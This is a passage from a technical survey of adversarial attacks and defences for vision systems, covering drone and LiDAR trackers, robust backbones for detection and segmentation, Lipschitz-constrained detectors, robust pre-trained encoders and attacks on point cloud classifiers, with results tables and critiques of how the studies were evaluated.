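Drones have little computing power, so AVTrack and similar trackers run only the layers they need. Before each optional block of the network, a gate computes a score and skips the block if the score is below a threshold. Liang and colleagues point out that this makes the output discontinuous. If the threshold is 0.5, a change in the score from 0.501 to 0.499 makes the tracker skip a block it would otherwise have run, even if the image has barely changed.

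The attack trains a generator to push every gate's score to the other side of its threshold, while also disrupting the features and the final response. With a budget of 0.025 (about 6/255), AVTrack's success score on the drone dataset DTB70 fell from 65.0 to 8.2, though the tracker still ran at 62.5 frames per second. Only about 4% of gates flipped in blocks 2 to 4, but the error grew from block to block, and 89% flipped in blocks 8 to 11. LGTrack, which has gates on only three blocks, still scored 37.6 under attack.

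To separate the effect of the gates from that of the altered image, Liang and colleagues recorded the gate decisions and swapped them.

| Image | Gate decisions | Success score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 65.0 |
| Attacked | Attacked | 8.2 |
| Attacked | Clean | 50.4 |
| Clean | Attacked | 37.0 |

Restoring the gates' original decisions recovers 74% of the loss, while the wrong decisions alone cause 49% of it. These percentages add up to more than 100, so the altered image and the wrong decisions do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone. The gates are a weakness, but an attacker doesn't need to target them, since RTAA reached 12.4 without doing so.

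### A second sensor

An event camera reports changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen, which helps with fast motion and poor light. In *Adversarial Attack for RGB-Event based Visual Object Tracking*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked CEUTrack, a tracker that combines these events with colour frames. They ran ten steps of PGD on each frame, starting from the previous frame's perturbation, and both changed pixels and moved events in space and time. On the COESOT dataset, precision (the share of frames in which the predicted box's centre is close enough to the target's) fell from 75.8% to 5.1%.

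When Chen and colleagues attacked only the colour frames, CEUTrack's precision fell to 5.0%. Precision stayed at 75.0% when they attacked only the events, but these were supplied as voxels, a format the tracker barely uses. Given voxels alone, it reaches just 12.6% without any attack. When they instead stacked the events into picture-like frames, which the tracker can use well, attacking only the events reduced precision from 74.5% to 21.6%. A second sensor offers little protection if the tracker fails whenever either input is wrong.

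The result is harder to interpret because random noise alone reduced CEUTrack's precision from 75.8% to 22.9%. In the drone study, noise lowered AVTrack's success by only about three points. Either CEUTrack is unusually fragile or Chen and colleagues used much stronger noise. They mention that their noise left visible artefacts, which suggests it was stronger.

### Point cloud trackers

In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR Point Cloud Tracking Against Adversarial Attack*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four single-object trackers that follow a car or pedestrian through LiDAR scans. Overlap between 3D boxes is awkward to differentiate, so they wrote a different loss for each design. For P2B and BAT, which score candidate boxes, the loss raises the confidence of candidates far from the target. For STNet, which scores positions on a top-down map, the loss moves the highest score to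 another position. For M2Track, which predicts how far the target has moved between scans, the loss shifts that estimate by the size of the target.

The table gives success scores for cars on the driving dataset KITTI. TAPG is the paper's own transfer attack, run on P2B and applied to the other trackers. TAN is an earlier attack that uses a trained generator.

| Tracker | No attack | Random directions | TAPG | TAN | PGD |
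|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2B | 56.8 | 51.5 | 41.6 | 34.5 | 20.4 |
| BAT | 63.3 | 58.7 | 53.3 | 37.7 | 43.1 |
| STNet | 67.3 | 65.2 | 61.5 | 53.6 | 21.4 |
| M2Track | 67.5 | 66.0 | 53.6 | 38.4 | 6.6 |

As with images, direct PGD usually does far more damage than a transfer attack. BAT is the exception, because TAN beat PGD there without using BAT's gradients. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of result as a warning sign, which suggests that PGD was weak against BAT, not that BAT is robust. TAN also changes the point cloud more than TAPG, which concentrates on points inside the predicted box and keeps the Chamfer distance low. Part of the gap between TAN and TAPG therefore reflects the size of the change.

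The attacks did less damage on nuScenes, whose scans are sparser. Tian and colleagues think that training on sparse data makes trackers more tolerant of shifted points. But STNet's results don't fit this explanation well. On nuScenes, PGD cut its score by 4% for cars and 63% for pedestrians. Sparse data should help with both, so the attack may have worked badly on cars.

### Defences

The rules for creating and deleting tracks already act as a defence, but tuning them involves a trade-off. Deleting tracks after 5 missed frames instead of 60 limits how long a hijacked track can drift. But if an attacker fools the detector in each frame with probability 0.9, it also raises the chance of erasing a car's track from 0.2% to 59%. Requiring more detections before creating a track blocks brief false objects, but it also lengthens the time a real car goes without a track after a hijacking.

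Wu and colleagues mention looking for sudden outliers over time, which could catch an attack on one or two frames but might miss a universal pattern present from the start. For trackers that skip layers, Liang and colleagues suggest randomising the gates, replacing the hard threshold with a gradual one, or using adversarial training that takes the gates into account. The score of 50.4 with the original gate decisions gives some idea of what stable gates might achieve against the present attack. An adaptive attacker would optimise against the path the tracker takes instead of targeting the gates.

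## Training segmentation and detection models to resist attack

Most of the defended models described so far were adversarially trained only on their final task. Their backbones came from ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so the models had to learn all their robustness from the task's own dataset. These datasets are small. PASCAL VOC has 16,551 training images for detection and 8,498 for segmentation, while ImageNet has over a million. Li and colleagues, working on detectors, and Croce and colleagues, working on segmentation, started instead from backbones already adversarially trained on ImageNet. With the same amount of training on the task, their models resisted attacks better and made fewer mistakes on clean images. This is the clearest success so far in transferring robustness from image classification.

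### The recipe

1. Take the backbone of a classifier that someone has adversarially trained on ImageNet, usually at 4/255. RobustBench and other collections offer many of these for download.
2. Add the detection or segmentation layers, which have had no adversarial training.
3. Train the whole model on the task, using adversarial versions of the images made by attacking the model's own task loss.
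4. For a detector, change the backbone more slowly than the other layers, so that the new training doesn't undo the old.

The table gives the main settings for PASCAL VOC. Croce and colleagues call their version PIR-AT.

| Setting | Faster R-CNN (detection) | UPerNet (segmentation, PIR-AT) |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T |
| Training attack | FreeAT, 4 repeats per batch | PGD, 5 steps of 0.01, budget 4/255 |
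| Epochs | 24 | 50 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.0001, backbone 0.00001 | 0.001 throughout |

Training with five-step PGD takes about six times as much computation as ordinary training, because each model update needs five gradient computations for the attack and one for the update itself. FreeAT avoids most of this extra computation by using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the model. A single pass can compute both how to change the pixels to raise the loss and how to change the parameters to lower it, but PGD training uses only the first result during its attack steps. FreeAT repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up, and makes correspondingly fewer passes over the dataset. With four repeats, it makes six passes instead of 24, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training.

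The number of repeats affects both clean accuracy and robustness. With two, Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 75.7 on clean images and 25.7 under the attack on its class loss. With four, it had 69.7 and 32.2, and with six, 64.7 and 31.1. Ten-step PGD training gave almost the same result (68.9 and 32.4) as four repeats, but it needs 11 gradient computations per update instead of one.

### How much the backbone contributes

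With the full recipe, Faster R-CNN's AP50 under the class-loss attack rose from 19.0 to 32.2 at 8/255. Its clean score rose from 58.5 to 69.7, still well below the 80.4 of an ordinary detector. To find out which part of the recipe was responsible, Li and colleagues separately varied the backbone, optimizer and backbone learning rate. Every model in their table was adversarially trained on PASCAL VOC.

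| Starting point | Optimizer | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | Class attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet backbone | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Backbone of an ordinary VOC detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
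| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

Changing the backbone alone raised the score under attack from 19.0 to 29.0, which is 10 of the 13.2 points gained. But training with AdamW at the full learning rate lost most of this gain, presumably because it changed the backbone too much. Freezing the backbone worked far better, even though the backbone then had no training on detection. Learning rates between a hundredth and a tenth of the full rate all gave similar results.

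Longer training didn't make up for the lack of a robust backbone. Li and colleagues trained detectors with ordinary backbones for up to ten times as long, but the detectors' robustness levelled off far below that of detectors trained with the recipe. The gain also depended on the detector. SSD, which they ran on smaller images, improved only from 20.7 to 25.2 with plain adversarial training.

### The backbone or the detection layers?

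Li and colleagues then trained Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS and the transformer DN-DETR on COCO. The table shows AP50 under the class-loss attack at 4/255. Each row uses one backbone, and the percentages are the robust accuracy of the original ImageNet classifiers under AutoAttack.

| Backbone | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 18.6 | 17.7 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50, robust (36.4%) | 25.5 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
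| ConvNeXt-T, robust (44.4%) | 29.8 | 29.5 | 28.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, more robust (48.8%) | 32.4 | 31.7 | 32.0 |

With a given backbone, the three detectors score within 2.5 points of each other. With a given detector, the score rises by about 14 points from the worst backbone to the best. The last two rows are the most informative because they share an architecture and differ only in adversarial training on ImageNet. The backbone with 4.4 points more robust accuracy on ImageNet also scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher in AP50 on COCO.

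The type of detector matters more under some other attacks. When the attack targets both losses, the Faster R-CNN with the best backbone scores 35.9 and the FCOS scores 30.4. But a detector's robustness is its lowest score across the attacks, and those scores are again close for the three detectors, at 30.4 to 32.4.

One possible explanation is that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the layers, so suppressing it early works best. Li and colleagues tested this by splitting a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier into two halves with roughly equal numbers of parameters, then adversarially training one half and leaving the other unchanged. Training the early half gave 38.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 9.9% for the late half, and clean accuracy was also higher. The result fits the explanation, but they did not repeat the experiment on a detector.

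They also made the backbones of all three detectors deeper and the detection layers smaller, so that the detectors ran at least as fast as before. AP50 under attack rose by a modest 0.8 to 1.6 points, with no loss on clean images. The recipe also worked for panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. It scored 20.6 under attack, compared with 15.9 for an earlier defence tested against a weaker attack.

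### Robust segmentation models

Croce and colleagues tested their models with SEA, the ensemble attack described earlier. Each column of the table is one model, labelled with its dataset, backbone and number of epochs. Each cell shows pixel accuracy followed by mIoU, both in percent. All models had five-step adversarial training at 4/255.

| Budget | VOC, ordinary, 50 | VOC, ordinary, 300 | VOC, robust, 50 | ADE20K, ordinary, 128 | ADE20K, robust, 32 | ADE20K, robust, 128 |
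|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.9 / 73.1 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 68.8 / 25.2 | 70.5 / 31.7 |
| 4/255 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 52.2 / 12.8 | 56.2 / 13.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 |
| 8/255 | 65.3 / 28.2 | 71.5 / 35.1 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 24.6 / 3.3 | 30.6 / 5.0 | 26.4 / 4.9 |
| 12/255 | 22.0 / 4.7 | 23.7 / 5.1 | 28.1 / 5.5 | 2.5 / 0.2 | 4.5 / 0.6 | 3.1 / 0.4 |

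On PASCAL VOC, 50 epochs with a robust backbone gave about the same result as 300 epochs with an ordinary one, so the main benefit there was a sixfold reduction in training time. In detection, by contrast, extra training with an ordinary backbone didn't close the gap. The sixfold figure excludes the time for adversarial training on ImageNet, which takes three or four times as long as ordinary training, but anyone who downloads a public robust backbone can skip that step.

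Starting from a robust backbone helped most when the training attack was weak. Two attack steps and 50 epochs are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust, but a segmentation model trained the same way from an ordinary backbone had only 2.6% pixel accuracy under attack with perturbations of 4/255. Starting from a robust backbone raised this to 86.7%.

Replacing ConvNeXt-T with the larger ConvNeXt-S helped very little. At 8/255, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 71.0% and mIoU rose from 34.6% to 36.4%.

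SEA is a strong white-box test. Halmosi and colleagues later ran ten attacks on the smaller PASCAL VOC model, which left it with almost the same pixel accuracy as SEA had. The evidence for the detectors' robustness is weaker because Li and colleagues tested them with three versions of 20-step PGD.

### Limits of the recipe

Robust training reduces clean performance by an amount that depends on the task. On PASCAL VOC, the segmentation model lost only 0.7 points of pixel accuracy and 2 points of mIoU compared with ordinary training. On the more varied ADE20K, it lost 5 points of accuracy and 9.4 of mIoU. The detectors lost 10.7 points of AP50 on PASCAL VOC and about 13 on COCO.

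Robustness also drops quickly beyond the training budget. The PASCAL VOC segmentation model was trained at 4/255 and still works fairly well at 8/255, but its mIoU is only 5.5% at 12/255. Li and colleagues tested each detector at a single budget, 8/255 on PASCAL VOC and 4/255 on COCO, so it is unclear how fast the detectors fail as the budget grows. Neither study tested L2 budgets or patches.

Rare classes are much less robust than pixel accuracy suggests. On PASCAL VOC, labelling every pixel as background would give about 74% pixel accuracy under any attack, more than the robust model's 71.7% at 8/255, but an mIoU of only 3.5%. The robust model's mIoU is 34.6%, so it still finds many objects. On ADE20K, an attack at 4/255 leaves the model with 79% of its clean pixel accuracy but only 54% of its clean mIoU, which suggests that less common classes fail first. At 8/255 its mIoU is 4.9%, too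 low to be useful.

Small objects have the same problem in detection. On COCO, the recipe raised Faster R-CNN's AP under the class-loss attack from 15.5 to 22.2 for large objects, but only from 4.1 to 5.6 for small ones. Without an attack, an ordinary detector scores 24.3 on small objects.

### Attacks designed for training

Another approach keeps the ordinary backbone and uses a better attack during training. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents EroSeg, which first targets the pixels that are easiest to change, those the model labels correctly with a confidence below 0.8. The threshold rises to 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.98 after three, so the attack spreads from uncertain pixels, often near object edges, to their more stable neighbours. The attack also gives errors on objects more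 weight than errors on background.

Song and colleagues trained DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC with seven attack steps and tested it against perturbations of up to 8/255. Training with EroSeg gave an mIoU of 71.5% on clean images and 26.6% under 20-step PGD, compared with 65.8% and 25.1% for training with plain PGD, so the gain was mostly on clean images. Croce and colleagues had also tried their specialised attack losses in training and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

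The robust scores may overstate how well the models resist attack. Song and colleagues tested only with PGD and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, not SEA. Doubling the number of PGD steps from 10 to 20 cut the EroSeg model's mIoU from 39.9% to 26.6%, so more steps would probably have lowered it further. Their attacks also left an undefended model with 5.5%, while SEA left a different undefended model with 0.6% at an eighth of the budget.

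The step size may be part of the problem. Song and colleagues list α = 0.001 without defining α, which usually means the step size. If their PGD tests used this value and started from the clean image, 20 steps could change a colour value by at most 0.02, or about 5/255, which is less than the stated budget of 8/255. Their training objective also combines clean and adversarial images. Halmosi and colleagues found that models trained on batches of half clean and half adversarial images had almost no accuracy left under stronger attacks, so EroSeg-AT should be tested against those attacks too.

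### Limiting how much each layer can amplify a change

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist particular attacks. Lébé and colleagues instead limit how strongly the detector can react to any small change. A network $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every input $x$ and change $\delta$. The constants of successive layers multiply to give an upper bound for the whole network. Ten layers with a constant of 2 could amplify a change by up to 1,024, whereas ten layers with a constant of 1 can't amplify it at all.

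LipSSD, the detector by Lébé and colleagues, is an SSD in which almost every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its convolutions use nearly orthogonal weight matrices, which keep a signal roughly the same size whatever its direction. The layers that predict box positions have no such limit, and Lébé and colleagues do not offer a certificate. The table gives mAP at 50% overlap. LARD contains simulated views of runways from aircraft.

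| Dataset and L2 budget | SSD, clean | SSD, class attack | LipSSD, clean | LipSSD, class attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | 78.7 | 1.8 | 56.6 | 16.6 |
| KITTI, 1 | 79.8 | 22.9 | 76.8 | 65.3 |
| LARD, 1 | 95.1 | 2.6 | 94.8 | 22.4 |

These budgets allow only small changes when spread evenly over an image. An L2 norm of 3 changes each colour value in a 300-by-300 image by about 1.5 brightness steps. The KITTI and LARD images are 1,024 by 1,024, so a norm of 1 changes each value by a seventh of a step, though an attacker may concentrate the change in fewer pixels. At a budget of 3 on KITTI, LipSSD kept 48.9 under the box-loss attack, compared with 7.0 for the ordinary SSD.

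On PASCAL VOC, adversarial training does better than LipSSD. An SSD trained with MTD scored 64.1 on clean images and 16.8 under the class-loss attack at a budget of 5. LipSSD had a lower clean score and scored about the same under attack at a budget of only 3. Lébé and colleagues also combined MTD with a looser version of LipSSD. At a budget of 5, the combination beat MTD alone on all four attacks that were not used in training, including 53.7 to 38.4 on mislabelling. But its lowest score under any attack was 13.2, compared with 15.1 for MTD alone.

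LipSSD was tested against six white-box attacks of 40 to 100 steps through the full detector, a stronger test than EroSeg-AT had. It has not been tested against a black-box attack or one designed around its constraints. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary SSD. The orthogonality constraint also rules out starting from existing pre-trained weights, so LipSSD can't use the public robust backbones that made the other recipe so effective.

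### One robust encoder for many tasks

Many systems now use a large pre-trained encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2 as a frozen backbone and train only a small output layer for each task. An attack on the encoder can affect every task at once. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) used PGD at 3/255 to reduce the segmentation mIoU of a DINOv2 system on PASCAL VOC from 79.3% to 10.5%. If adversarial training could make the encoder robust, models for new tasks might be robust without further adversarial training.

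*Robust CLIP* (2024) trains CLIP's image encoder so that the features of an attacked image stay close to the original encoder's features of the clean one. This method, called FARE, needs no labels. At an attack strength of 4/255, attacks shifted ordinary CLIP's features by an average of 904 on the paper's distance measure and the FARE encoder's by 82. FARE training moved the features of clean images by only 48, compared with 293 for an earlier method, TeCoA. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, could therefore use the new encoder without retraining. The paper measured only clean performance for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA because attacks would have taken too much computation.

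Robust encoders can even improve accuracy on clean images for some tasks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used them to judge which of two images looks more like a third, and clean accuracy rose by 3 to 7%.

Stable features don't guarantee a robust system, though. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested a DINO encoder trained with DeACL, another method that keeps the features of clean and attacked images close together. They froze the encoder, added a linear layer for each task, and ran two attacks at 8/255. One pushed the features as far as possible from their original values, and the other attacked the task's output directly.

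| Dataset and score | No attack | Attack on features | Attack on task output |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10, accuracy | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| PASCAL VOC, mIoU | 51% | 30% | 2% |
| ADE20K, mIoU | 24% | 14% | 1% |

The feature attack was weak here, although it reduced undefended encoders to near-zero performance. The likely reason is that it is designed to move the features far in any direction, while the linear layer may be sensitive to only a few directions. A short move in one of those directions is enough to change the answer, and only an attack on the task's output is designed to find it.

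Kowalczuk and colleagues blame the difference between the training data and the test data, since the encoder did best on STL10, whose images come from ImageNet. But Li and colleagues also used backbones trained on ImageNet, and these worked well on other datasets, even when frozen. Those backbones had learned from class labels, and the detection layers on top also had adversarial training. Kowalczuk and colleagues' linear layers apparently had only ordinary training, so training them adversarially would help show which of these differences matters.

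A newer method, *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), combines several encoders and compares their confidence. It uses a single round of adversarial training meant to serve every task, and is designed to stop attackers who don't know the final task. Kowalczuk and colleagues' results show why such a defence also needs testing against attackers who know that task.

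Processing the image before it reaches the encoder avoids retraining. Belousov and colleagues reduced each colour channel to three levels, using a dithering method that spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, and then blurred the result. Segmentation mIoU was 72.1% on clean images and 64.6% under the strongest attack that didn't use knowledge of the defence. They also tested adaptive attacks that computed gradients as if rounding left the image unchanged, and report that the defence remained effective. All these attacks used a budget of 3/255, less than half the usual 8/255.

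Using a different backbone for each task may also limit the damage from an attack. Chen and colleagues suggest this for driving systems because attacks tend to transfer best between similar models. Unlike a single robust encoder, separate backbones would multiply the computation a vehicle needs for every frame.

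## Testing point cloud classifiers

The first attacks on point cloud classifiers were adapted from image attacks and changed point coordinates instead of colour values. Most were tested on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 CAD objects in 40 classes, with 2,468 of them for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from each object's surface. The most common targets are PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. PointNet++ applies PointNet to small neighbourhoods and then to groups of them, while DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features for the links. Without an attack, all three classify about 90% of the objects correctly.

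### From pixels to points

FGSM changes every value by the same amount, so if it is applied directly to coordinates, each point can move only along a diagonal, towards one of the eight corners of a cube. Liu and colleagues therefore compared three ways of scaling the gradient. If $g_i$ is the gradient for point $i$ and $g$ is the gradient for the whole cloud, the point moves by

$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i), \qquad \varepsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\|g\|_2}$$

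Suppose a cloud has two points with gradients (3, 4, 12) and (0.3, 0.4, 1.2), and ε is 0.1. The first formula moves both points by 0.1 along every axis. The second moves both by 0.1 in the direction of their gradients. The third moves the point with the larger gradient by almost 0.1 and the other by only 0.01. This concentrates the change where the classifier is most sensitive, but it can leave a few points far from the object.

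JSMA, the saliency attack described earlier, moves one point in each of ten rounds. It picks the point whose movement would most effectively lower the correct class's score and raise the others.

These attacks can produce obvious spikes, which Liu and colleagues tried to remove in two ways. Clipping lets each point move no farther than the average gap between neighbouring points. Projection, described earlier, keeps each point on its own triangle of the 3D model. The table gives success rates on ModelNet40.

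| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled over the cloud, one step | 58.8% | 36.5% |
| Scaled over the cloud, ten steps | 90.1% | 96.4% |
| The same, with clipping | 77.0% | 91.2% |
| The same, with projection | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| Scaled per point, ten steps | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| JSMA | 56.4% | 9.8% |

PointNet++ resists JSMA, probably because it first groups nearby points, so one distant point has little influence. In PointNet, a single stray point can set the value of a feature for the whole object.

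The clipping and projection results suggest that attacks need to move points off the surface but don't need large spikes. With projection, larger budgets raised the success rate to only 30% to 40%. However, projection does more than keep points on the surface, since it also stops them from crossing into the next triangle where the surface continues.

Even the projected attack's success rates of 26.0% and 24.5% may overstate the danger, because some ModelNet40 classes, such as chair and stool, are hard for people to tell apart. On 16 classes with more distinctive shapes, the projected attack succeeded on only 4.3% of objects with PointNet and 4.6% with PointNet++, while the unrestricted attack still succeeded on 74.2% and 92.2%. Most of the successful projected attacks on the full dataset therefore probably made the classifiers mistake one class for a similar one.

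### Searching for the smallest change

Xiang and colleagues adapted a targeted attack that Carlini and Wagner had designed for images. It minimises

$$\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ 0\Big) + \lambda\,D(x,x')$$

where $Z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$, $t$ is the class the attacker wants, and $D$ measures the change. The first term falls to zero once the target class has the highest score, and from then on the attack only makes the change smaller. A ten-step search for the best weight λ finds the smallest change that still works.

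This attack succeeded on PointNet for all 2,250 combinations of object and target class. The perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.30, or about 0.009 per point if spread evenly. Adding points instead of shifting them also always worked and took an average of 51 to 88 new points, depending on the distance measure.

A harder version of the attack is limited to adding one to three compact clusters of points. It starts the clusters where critical points, the ones that survive max pooling, lie close together in objects of the target class. One cluster succeeded 78.8% of the time but had to be 0.54 across, about a quarter of the object's full width. Three clusters, each 0.18 across, succeeded 99.3% of the time. Xiang and colleagues also added miniature aeroplanes to imitate an attacker's small drones hovering around an object. One aeroplane succeeded 54.6% of the time and three succeeded 97.3%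 of the time.

### Deleting the points that matter

Deletion has no gradient, since a point is either present or absent. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, replace it with a gradual move towards the centre of the object, where a point reveals little about the shape. PointNet gave the same answer for over 95% of objects whether they deleted 100 points or moved them to the centre. With $r_i$ as the point's distance from the centre, its score is

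$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^{2}$$

A high score means that pulling the point inwards would raise the loss. If the slope is −0.2 for two points at distances 0.5 and 1, their scores are 0.05 and 0.2, so the attack deletes the outer one first. It deletes five points at a time and then recalculates the scores, because the importance of a point depends on which others remain.

Using the gradient to choose which 200 of the 1,024 points to delete reduced accuracy to 44.3% for PointNet, 58.5% for PointNet++ and 64.2% for DGCNN. PointNet's accuracy was 87.7% when the 200 points were chosen at random and 58.1% when they were the points that supply the most max-pooled features, so the gradient identifies influential points better than the pooling layer alone.

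Some of these errors are not adversarial examples, because the original label no longer fits the remaining shape. The deleted points tend to form clusters, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues note that people also mistake some of the remaining shapes for other objects.

### Keeping the shape smooth

Later attacks add rules about how neighbouring points move. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu and Cheung, 2026) describes several. An attack usually called KNN penalises points that stray from their nearest neighbours, and GeoA3, by Wen and colleagues, preserves local curvature. HiT-ADV, from *Hide in Thicket*, moves a point's neighbours along with it, with distant neighbours moving less. With a Gaussian weight of width 0.1, a neighbour at distance 0.1 gets 61% of the full weight and one at distance 0.2 gets 14%, so the surface gets a shallow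 dent instead of a spike.

Researchers disagree about which direction to move points in so that the change is least noticeable. One attack in Liu and Cheung's survey moves each point only within the plane tangent to the surface. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) moves points only perpendicular to the surface. The first approach preserves the surface but changes the spacing of the points, while the second mostly preserves the spacing but can roughen the surface.

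*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026) introduces UAtt3D, an attack that does not try to move points as little as possible. It estimates the surface from the points, redistributes most of them evenly over it, and then fine-tunes their positions to cause an error. The Chamfer distance is small even though most points move, because each new point lies close to some old one. On PointNet++, the distance was 0.0028, compared with 0.021 for AdvPC, an older attack.

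In a study with 1,760 answers, participants chose the best-looking of four point clouds, one of which came from UAtt3D. They picked the UAtt3D cloud 81% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. This suggests that people can see a difference but mistake the altered cloud for a better scan.

UAtt3D fooled DGCNN on 99.4% of objects from real scans and on 91% to 97% of damaged ModelNet40 objects. This also qualifies the earlier result about staying on the surface, because points close to the surface can evidently cause far more errors than the projection test suggested if the attack can rearrange them freely. However, fine-tuning may move some points off the true surface. Testing the redistributed clouds without fine-tuning would show how many errors come from the new spacing alone.

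### Why attacks transfer poorly

Xiang and colleagues' shifted points fooled PointNet++ 3.9% of the time and DGCNN 1.9%. They fooled a second PointNet, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights, just 5.5% of the time. These rates are probably low largely because the search for the smallest change stops just past the first model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary lies elsewhere. The three added clusters are larger features, and they fooled the second PointNet 48.3% of the time and DGCNN 16.9%.

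Architecture also affects how well attacks transfer between classifiers. In PointNet, a point that supplies no maximum in max pooling has a zero gradient, so a gradient attack does not move it. The attack therefore disturbs the critical points, which do supply a maximum, and preserves most of the neighbourhoods from which DGCNN computes its features. Conversely, many of the points moved by an attack on DGCNN may have no effect on PointNet's output.

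Liu and colleagues report that one-step attacks transfer better than ten-step attacks, with success rates of 30.6% and 14.7% from PointNet to PointNet++. Early work on images found the same pattern, which researchers attributed to overfitting to the source model. But these rates include only examples that fooled PointNet, which the one-step attack did for 39.8% of objects and the ten-step attack for 74.2%. As a share of all objects attacked, the rates are almost equal, at about 12% and 11%.

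### What 3DTAB measured

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced 3DTAB, a benchmark for how well adversarial examples transfer between point cloud classifiers. It uses 1,000 ModelNet40 objects, 25 from each class. The attacker makes adversarial examples on PointNet and tests them on eight other architectures.

Their own attack, OPS, is designed to avoid overfitting to PointNet. At each of ten steps, it averages 26 gradients, one from the current cloud and 25 from copies with random shifts and transformations such as rotations. A change that raises the loss for all these copies is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of the source model. The table gives success rates and the largest shift each attack used.

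| Attack | Shift used | PointNet (direct) | DGCNN | Point Transformer v1 | Average of eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.17 | 99.4% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 24% |
| GeoA3 | 0.08 | 85.7% | 26.8% | 27.5% | 32% |
| HiT-ADV | 0.11 | 90.3% | 4.7% | 13.2% | 11% |
| AdvPC | 0.06 | 99.6% | 19.7% | 15.8% | 26% |
| PF-Attack | 0.16 | 93.5% | 38.1% | 34.2% | 49% |
| OPS | 0.06 | 93.4% | 50.0% | 38.2% | 57% |
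| OPS | 0.18 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 91.6% | 96% |

The first three attacks were designed to preserve the shape rather than to transfer between models. OPS beats the others with a shift of 0.06, which is about 13 cm on the car from the earlier example. At 0.18, or 40 cm, it succeeds against almost every model, but a shift that large may ruin the shape. Testing random shifts of the same size would show how much of the 96% is due to the attack.

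Guo and colleagues also tested OPS on images, with a budget of 16/255, which they treat as roughly equivalent to 0.06. Examples made on the small classifier ResNet-18 fooled seven other image classifiers 81% of the time on average. The lowest rate, 58.7% on a vision transformer, was slightly above the average for point clouds. The image and point cloud budgets aren't on a common scale, but the comparison supports the view that transfer is harder in 3D.

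### Attacking through a shared description of shape

CFG, an attack from *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025), corrupts the features that contribute most to the classification, on the premise that these are the same across architectures.

CoSA, the attack in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, alters a compressed version of each point cloud instead of adjusting the points directly. A separately trained autoencoder compresses the cloud into 384 numbers, which CoSA approximates as a mixture of five typical shapes from the object's class. CoSA then alters those shapes along three shared directions, turns the result back into points, and clips any change beyond the budget.

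The paper tests both attacks on PointNet, DGCNN, PCT (a transformer) and PointMamba (a newer design that processes points as a sequence). The success rates in the table are averages over all 12 pairs of different source and target models, with a budget of 0.18. ScanObjectNN contains real indoor scans. The Chamfer distances are for ModelNet40 adversarial examples made using PointNet.

| Attack | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN | Chamfer distance (× 0.001) |
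|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack | 3.0% | 13.6% | 0.04 |
| KNN | 16.3% | 48.9% | 0.46 |
| PF-Attack | 30.8% | 51.9% | 2.53 |
| CFG | 36.5% | 59.9% | 3.56 |
| CoSA | 51.0% | 68.7% | 1.75 |

CoSA transfers better than CFG with about half the distortion. CFG's premise holds only in part, since the ModelNet40 examples it generated on PointMamba fooled the other three models just 10% to 13% of the time. With CoSA, PointNet was usually the hardest model to fool, with success rates of 36% to 40%, as expected given that it ignores most points.

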